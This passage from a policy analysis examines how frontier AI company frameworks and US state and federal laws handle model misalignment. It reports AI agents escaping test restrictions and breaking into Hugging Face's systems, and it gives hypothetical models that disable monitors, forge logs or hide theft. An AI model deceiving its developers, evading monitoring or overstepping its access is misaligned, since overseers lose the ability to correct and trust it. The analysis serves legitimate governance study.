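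The Critical cyber rating also made misalignment a formal concern in Astra's release. OpenAI decided that its safeguards had to protect against unauthorised actions by the model as well as malicious users. It extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, and estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work covered. OpenAI took these measures because of Astra's capabilities, and a less capable model with equally uncertain goals would not have reached the threshold.

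The companies therefore treat uncertainty about a model's abilities differently from uncertainty about its goals. On August 7 OpenAI acted because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic could not fully rule out misalignment in Claude Opus 4.6, but it kept the model on the market. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in August, Axios reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

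A company can apply a strict rule about dangerous capabilities and still release models too weak to have them. No current model could meet an equally strict rule about hidden goals, so that rule would stop every release. This makes a strict rule about hidden goals unattractive, but it does not explain why the frameworks lack a weaker one, such as a minimum standard of evidence that rises as a model is given more access.

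### Revised commitments to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had promised to do this alone if necessary, but Version 3.0 removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of the industry recommendations were previously Anthropic's own commitments.

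Anthropic argued that if one company paused development while others continued, the world could become less safe. Developers with weaker protections would determine how fast the field moved, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two circumstances, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a competitor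 with weak safeguards, when the pressure to relax precautions would probably be greatest.

If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards weaken across the industry, since each company can point to the others.

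OpenAI has since moved towards stricter rules for training. In August 2026 it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation. If OpenAI makes this a requirement, it would have to justify continuing a run before knowing how capable the finished model would be. For now OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration and its guidelines as early.

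Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, though no commitment clearly required it to. Amodei announced the pause on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic's policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it sees fit since April, and version 3.4 was still in force on December 2. The company can end a voluntary pause just as freely, and a pause on general release does not by itself stop staff from using a model internally.

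## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and a company that violates its own framework can be fined. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027, unless Congress overrides them.

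### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

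- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Helping someone with a weapon is misuse. A cyberattack could be either misuse or misalignment, because a model might carry one out on a criminal's orders or on its own initiative. Evading control comes closest to misalignment, although a thief could also tell a stolen model to evade its developer.

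The break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of the required scale of harm. A £10 million theft that a bookkeeping model committed and hid would also fall short, however misaligned the model was, unless its developer could foresee that the same behaviour might cause a far larger loss.

### When the duties arise

Misalignment enters the law at four points, and the resulting duties arise at different times.

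| What the model does or might do | What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Evades control, with a possible catastrophe as the result | Cover the risk in its framework | Before harm |
| Circumvents oversight while the developer uses it internally | Describe how it assesses and manages the catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of its assessments | Before harm |
| Deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Report the incident within 15 days of discovering it | After the deception, even if nobody is hurt |
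| Escapes control and causes death or injury | Report the incident within 15 days of discovering it | After harm |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The duties in the first two rows apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The clause on deception is the law's most direct treatment of misalignment, but it covers only deception that occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer uses a model to maintain its own monitoring software. If the model switches off a monitor and forges the log to hide this, the developer may have to report it. If the model logs the change accurately, the clause does not apply. The developer would have to report a loss of control, which the statute does not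 define, only if it killed or injured someone.

California's legislators narrowed this part of the bill before passing it. A State Assembly analysis of the late amendments lists a change that limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm.

Callahan's *OpenAI's Rogue Agent Breach Exposes a Regulatory Vacuum California Can't Close* argues that the reporting duty does not cover failures of containment during evaluations, such as the Hugging Face break-in. But the law excludes only deception during tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The break-in may still fall outside the law because it injured nobody and it is debatable whether agents that bypassed OpenAI's network restrictions were also deceiving the company. If OpenAI did file a report, the public might not know, because California exempts these reports from its public-records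 law. The state will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027.

### Capabilities in the framework

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the response to incidents. The central requirement is to define and assess thresholds for deciding "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The framework must then describe the safeguards the developer applies based on the results. If the assessment finds no dangerous capability, this part of the law requires no mitigation.

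The statute does not require developers to determine a model's goals or to disclose that they cannot. It refers to a model's objectives only in its general definition of an AI model, which covers systems that produce outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives".

SB 53's requirement about internal use comes closest to requiring an assessment of alignment. To estimate the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, a developer would normally consider whether the model is likely to try. But SB 53 does not prescribe a method, so the developer could argue instead that the model is not capable enough to succeed. Companies make this inability argument in their own frameworks, and it becomes weaker as models become more capable.

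SB 53 also sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, the law did not require any particular response.

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This could cover promises about a model's behaviour as well as its abilities. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week after xAI set a 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a similar release today could lead to a lawsuit if the law covered the model and the limit were part of the framework the law requires.

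The same duty gives companies a reason to promise less. According to Gallagher, who writes about the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes in companies' safety policies, Anthropic complied with SB 53 by publishing a separate, much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of using its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. She says the new document sets out levels of risk without binding safeguards for each. A company may also change the framework the law requires if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

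OpenAI took a similar course on May 28, 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the company's framework under California law (OpenAI, 2026). The framework names misalignment as a cause of loss of control, but it sorts the risk into three tiers based mainly on what a model can do. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. In the top tier, monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an attempt to evade human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself.

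### What SB 1047 would have required

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 53 as the milder successor to SB 1047.

SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Before training began, developers would have needed a way to shut the model down completely. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation. SB 53 has no comparable standard for releases, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. If a developer breaches the framework, the Attorney General can seek only a fine.

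For models with unverified goals, the most important loss from SB 1047 to SB 53 is the standard for releases. Under SB 1047, the developer of a very capable model would have needed grounds to think that the remaining risk was reasonable. It could have relied on evidence about the model's goals, limits on its abilities or strong controls. SB 1047 would not have required verified alignment, but a developer with none of this evidence would have struggled to defend a release. SB 53 instead requires the developer to describe and follow its own process.

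SB 1047 also defined a reportable incident more broadly. The definition included a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even without injury or deception.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 nevertheless defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it.

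### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 was about misalignment. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and rated its cyber capability High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment at this rating, and that OpenAI had broken California law by omitting them.

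OpenAI's framework has a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. For a High cyber rating, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risks column describes the risk that a model could bypass the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

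In the system card, OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that Codex had such autonomy, or that the model tended to sabotage research or try to escape. A spokesperson gave Nolan (2026) the same defence in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* and said OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

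OpenAI's account of what it meant is plausible, because a second table in the framework requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. AI Lab Watch, an outside reader that took the stricter view, was not certain of it either. In April 2025, long before the dispute, it wrote that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

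But the framework's wording supports the Midas Project's reading. The second table already covers models with long-range autonomy and a High rating of any kind, so the separate entry under cybersecurity would be redundant if it also required autonomy. The framework also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, so evidence of low autonomy would help OpenAI meet the requirement rather than exempt it.

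The evidence about autonomy was mixed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its own cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers found that Codex could still make new discoveries after tens of hours of analysis. But Codex solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks by the security firm Irregular, and in some of the firm's other tests it gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

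OpenAI assumed that Codex had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but it proceeded as if Codex lacked long-range autonomy, which it also could not measure well. A rule that applies only to models with a certain capability gives companies an incentive to conclude that their models lack it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, and there is no evidence that OpenAI did so here.

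For five months, OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of Codex models, and it thought the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring reviewed actions only after the models had taken them. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal report on safeguards for internal use, so the company's main evidence would not have met the standard if the framework did require such a report.

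Only California's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaching its framework. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In this case the public evidence came from OpenAI's system card, so the disclosure requirement was useful even though no independent body decided who was right before the model's release.

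The Hugging Face break-in revived the dispute in July. The models involved reportedly ran on their own for days. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, the Midas Project's founder told Nolan (2026) that OpenAI could no longer use a lack of autonomy as a defence. That is a strong argument about those models, but it does not show that Codex, an earlier model, had the same ability in February.

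OpenAI has promised to clarify the Preparedness Framework, but a future legal dispute would probably depend on the Frontier Governance Framework instead. That document has no entry linking a cyber rating to misalignment safeguards. It commits OpenAI more generally to reducing risks to an acceptable level before deployment.

### Differences in New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally closer to SB 1047. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarises the original as prohibiting deployments that pose risks of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which she signed in March 2026. The amended text on the New York State Senate website replaces the original provisions with a law about transparency and reporting. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute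 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that much of the new wording follows California's.

New York's RAISE Act differs from SB 53 mainly in enforcement. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The original maximums were ten times as high. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the act. The office could respond to new evidence faster than a legislature, but it would still be administering a law about disclosure.

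Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

An auditor with access to internal records could examine a dispute like the one over Codex more thoroughly than a watchdog reading published documents. But an annual audit might come months after a release, when staff and customers were already using the model. Gallagher also argues that auditing has little value if the standards are weak, since an auditor who checked Anthropic's compliance framework would probably find that the company had followed it. Auditors cannot test for hidden goals either, because researchers have not yet invented a test for them. But they could check whether a developer's claims about misalignment match its internal evidence,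 which outsiders currently cannot do.

### Models below the computing threshold

California and New York define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in early December that most of the Claude models the company had released that year fell below this threshold, including some that advanced the frontier of capability.

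Whether those models fall outside the laws depends on how each side counts computation. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. New York's definition, as set out in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, does the same.

Suppose a developer uses 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations to pre-train a model and 0.2 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning. The total, 0.9 × 10²⁶, is below the threshold. If the developer later improves the model with another 0.2 × 10²⁶ operations, the new version reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and becomes a frontier model, even though no single round of training reached the threshold. The rule does not mention computation spent on running other models, for example to write training text, so a developer might leave it out of the total.

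*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that its figure includes reinforcement learning. A figure for pre-training alone would be of little use in applying the law. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 therefore probably fall below the threshold in both states, though it is unclear whether Anthropic also counted everything that a model inherited from earlier versions.

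The laws may still cover the most powerful models, which could do the most damage. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that a statement about "most" models is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models using more than 10²⁶ operations, though this is an outsider's inference.

Training a single frontier model makes Anthropic a frontier developer, but most of SB 53's duties apply only to its frontier models. Anthropic must cover those models in its framework, publish transparency reports for them and report incidents involving them. SB 53 encourages Anthropic to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. If a Claude model below the threshold deceived its developer during real work, Anthropic would have no duty under this law to tell the state.

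The protection for whistleblowers is broader, covering catastrophic risks from any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), as long as the employer is a frontier developer and the employee's job involves safety incidents. Such an employee could lawfully warn the Attorney General about a smaller model even when the company had no duty to report. Companies that only use or build on other developers' models have no duties as frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. For example, a firm that only uses another developer's model for bookkeeping would have none of these duties.

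Researchers had mostly worried that thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European Union's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise expected regulators to face many qualifying models unless they raised their thresholds over time. Anthropic's disclosure shows that a threshold can also miss advanced models, because better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with less computation. Raising the threshold would exclude more of these models.

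*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended training compute as a first filter for finding models that need closer examination, and recommended that regulators update the threshold and combine it with other measures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies regardless of the legal compute thresholds, so the company's voluntary commitments can cover models that its legal framework does not.

Computation is a practical measure for lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Lawmakers could add pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning and which Pachocki has proposed using to set limits on development. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect what a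 model learns from reinforcement learning, which includes its training in honesty and much of its ability to solve problems. Neither computation nor pretraining loss would reveal a model's goals.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model so that it covers models at the frontier. The legislature would have to make the change. The department must also consider whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered, which is difficult when the definition depends on computation. According to 机器之心, McCandlish also said that people often overestimate the computation used to train Anthropic's models. Outsiders may therefore have assumed that the laws covered models that were below the threshold.

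## US federal measures: a cyber benchmark and bills that name loss of control

The state laws cover weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, singles out only cyberattacks. Several bills in Congress also name loss of control or scheming as dangers, but none specifies what evidence would show that a model is free of them.

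### A classified test of cyber ability

The order gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They must also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Agencies may share their assessments with developers, but the public will not learn which capabilities make a model count as covered.

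Developers of covered models have no new legal duties. Under a voluntary framework, a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose these partners together, and the partners would use their early access to help protect critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

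The order does not mention alignment, loss of control or a model's goals. Its section on crime directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. This approach fits poorly when an agent breaks in without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face the following month.

A cyber test still has some value against misalignment, because a model that hacks well could do more damage acting on its own. Officials could also use their 30 days to study how a model tends to behave, if the developer agreed. But a model with modest hacking skills would stay below the threshold whatever its goals, even if it were very good at sabotaging research.

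### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Later in June, the Commerce Department went beyond voluntary access by placing export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have the model find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them.

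The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access to both models.

The government's concern was misuse. Keeping foreign nationals away from a model may stop some of them from using it to attack American targets, but a model with dangerous aims of its own would be just as dangerous with an American user. Anthropic's account of the government's reasons does not include Mythos 5's test awareness, which had weakened the evidence about the model's goals.

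The government may have acted on the safeguard problem because it was easy to prove. Amazon's researchers could repeat their method in front of an official and produce a working exploit. Nobody could similarly demonstrate that Mythos 5 had a hidden goal, and Anthropic at the time rated its misalignment risk "very low". The episode is therefore a poor guide to how the government would respond to strong evidence of misalignment.

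### What the FRONTIER Act would assess

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers more dangers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. It had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) notes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

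Its duties increase with a developer's size. Every company that trains a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to hire a licensed verifier.

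The bill copies most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the clause on a model that evades the control of its developer or user, so misalignment is among the dangers it names. But its requirements for a developer's framework focus on capability. The developer must identify thresholds for judging whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", and use the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. The framework does not have to include evidence about what the model tends to do.

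The FRONTIER Act is weaker than California's SB 53 in one respect. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use, but the FRONTIER Act does not include this in its list of what frameworks must cover. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own disclosure rules on catastrophic risk. Some of the protection would remain, because large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, and could presumably add the missing requirement or require evidence about propensities.

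The Under Secretary would have less freedom to decide which models the bill covers. The bill keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and allows the Under Secretary to raise it but not to lower it. Anthropic disclosed in early December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below this threshold. Only another act of Congress could bring such models under the bill.

### Loss of control without an injury

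The FRONTIER Act is stricter about incident reporting than California's SB 53, which requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The federal bill lists "loss of control" without that condition and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. It also copies California's clause on a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring.

If a model switched off its developer's monitor and logged the change accurately, the developer would not have to report it in California but might have to report it as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act. The Hugging Face break-in would probably also count as a loss of control under the bill, because OpenAI's agents had escaped the restrictions meant to contain them. The bill excludes behaviour during certain tests from its deception clause, but not from its clause on loss of control.

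One can say only "probably" because the bill never defines loss of control. A developer could argue that it had not lost control of a model it could switch off at any time. The Under Secretary can specify by regulation what a report must contain, but the bill does not clearly authorise regulations on what counts as an incident.

### Licensed verifiers

The largest developers would have to give their verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needed. This access would close much of the audit gap. The verifier would report to the government at least every six months and describe anything that limited its assessment. If it could not tell whether a model had a hidden goal, it might have to say so in its report.

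Verifiers would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each.

Invented figures show how unverified goals would affect this judgement. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, while a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model is certainly able to cause one, and the safeguards would fail in one attempt out of five. The expected loss is

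$1 trillion × P(tries) × 0.2.

A verifier who thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will try arrives at $2 billion and approves, while one who thinks the chance is 50% arrives at $100 billion and objects. The break-even point is 25%, and with tests as weak as today's, two competent verifiers could fall on opposite sides of it without either being able to prove the other wrong.

Suppose better safeguards fail only 2% of the time. The expected loss is then at most $20 billion, even if the model is certain to try, so both verifiers can approve. The bill does not specify what evidence would establish a model's goals, but a developer with strong enough controls could meet its standard without establishing them. The standard also allows more risk as models become more useful, because larger benefits can outweigh a larger expected loss.

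Licensing could prove difficult because the Under Secretary may license a verifier only after finding every part of its plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. A strict official might conclude that no plan can ensure this while hidden goals remain untestable. But the largest developers have no duty to hire a verifier until the Under Secretary has licensed one, so rejecting every plan would leave them without a verifier. A more practical official would probably accept plans that relied on monitoring and restrictions.

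Verifiers would have some reason to report their doubts. They could lose their licences if models they had verified fell short, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But a critical report would not by itself stop a model. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill sets fines for denying access or misrepresenting facts to the government, but none for falling short of the acceptable level. Later regulations might make some corrections mandatory, though.

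### Suspension for an imminent risk

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination, would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring ten years in prison.

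Whether unverified goals could justify such an order depends on how the bill defines "imminent". It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material, so the risk has to exist now but the disaster need not be close. A Secretary could argue that a model already poses a material risk if it can evade its developer and both the monitoring and the evidence about its goals are weak.

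The developer would answer that unverified alignment is not evidence of misalignment. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to demonstrate "adequate evidence" for the order, which would favour the developer because evidence about a model's goals is hard to obtain. A cyber case would be easier to prove, since the Secretary could produce a working exploit, as Amazon's researchers could have done in June.

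The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose. It could still argue that a restriction like the one in June had a different purpose, such as ordinary national security.

### Compulsory tests for scheming

In September 2025, ten months before the FRONTIER Act, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers whose systems exceeded a computing threshold would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Those that released a model without doing so would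 be fined at least $1 million a day.

This bill refers to misalignment more directly than the FRONTIER Act. It defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its human designers or operators. The department would report to Congress on any scheming it found, along with abilities such as self-replication. It would also collect data on how likely each model was to be involved in a harmful incident, which concerns propensity more than capability. It could demand a model's weights and training data, which interpretability researchers would need in order to look for hidden goals.

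The bill requires testers checking for misuse to use methods that match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) they expect people to use in the real world. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could meet a standard of that kind in principle. The bill sets no standard for scheming, so nobody could tell from its text how hard the department had to look or what result would be good enough.

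Developers would have to take part in the programme, but they would not have to pass its tests. A developer could still sell a model that schemed throughout the tests, provided it had supplied everything the department requested. The Secretary of Energy would recommend permanent standards to Congress within 360 days. Leaving those standards for later was reasonable in 2025, when nobody could have written a reliable pass mark for scheming. In the meantime, however, the bill would produce information but no protection beyond what developers chose to add.

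### A kill switch after an incident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, focuses on what happens once a model misbehaves. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that no existing law guarantees that ability. California's SB 1047 would have, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

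The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is almost a definition of misalignment. It applies when a model, outside of testing, pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". Examples include subverting a monitor and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights. The company would have to report such a scenario within 15 days, even if nobody was harmed. It would also have to report a model that concealed a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor.

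Read literally, the definition covers a bookkeeping model that moves three invoices into April to keep March under budget. A company with hundreds of millions of users might have to report so many incidents like this that the serious ones would be hard to find. Applying the definition also requires knowing what goal the model was pursuing. Investigators might infer this from a striking act, such as disabling a monitor, but a wrong ledger entry could result from either a hidden aim or a mistake.

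The bill might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which gave it much of its urgency. Lieu and Moran had a draft by July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke out. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents entered another company's systems, but the text is unclear on this point. Some exclusion is necessary, because otherwise companies would have to report every success of their own testers.

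The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after determining that an incident had occurred. Ignoring the order would cost a company up to $20 million a day. Before an incident, a company that could not verify its model's goals would be required to have little more than a way to switch the model off. That is useful because it works whatever the goals are, but someone has to notice a problem first. Nobody was watching when Anthropic's models hacked real websites during evaluations, so being able to switch them off would not have helped.

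A shutdown order would also require the company to preserve the model's weights and its records of what the model did. Researchers could then examine a model that had misbehaved in real use. Such a model would be better evidence of how misalignment arises than models with planted flaws, but researchers would get it only after people had been harmed.

### Anthropic's June proposal

In 2025, Amodei opposed compulsory scans of models, but by June 2026 he wanted compulsory testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they may fly. He proposed that outside evaluators test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government would have the power to block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

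He changed his position mainly because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security. He expected biological risks to follow soon and thought serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". So although the plan gives loss of control equal standing, evidence about a cyber capability made it urgent.

The rules in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Every six months, each developer would have to publish a report on the risk remaining in all four categories after its safeguards. This would, in effect, make Anthropic's own practice of publishing risk ratings a legal duty. An independent evaluator would see each unredacted report, use the company's most capable models, and state publicly whether it disagreed with the conclusions.

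Anthropic offers lawmakers a range of enforcement options. In one, a government agency could act if a required report was missing, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked the time or access to do the job properly. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The agency could fine the company, block its next models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

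This comes closer than the congressional bills to treating weak evidence as a reason to act. If a company kept an evaluator from seeing enough to judge a model's goals, the agency could block the company's next model. But if the evaluator had full access and still could not judge the goals, because nobody yet knows how, there would be no violation. The agency would then need a finding of significant risk to act. Anthropic does not define "significant", so the agency's ability to act could depend on whether the evaluator uses that word to describe the risk.

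Other parts of the proposal also cover loss of control less thoroughly. As in California, a loss of control would count as a reportable incident only if it caused death or injury. The recommendations for making society more resilient cover biology and cyberattacks in detail but give loss of control only a few sentences. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary with the same title as Amodei's essay, acknowledges that this part of the agenda is "less developed".

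### The October draft

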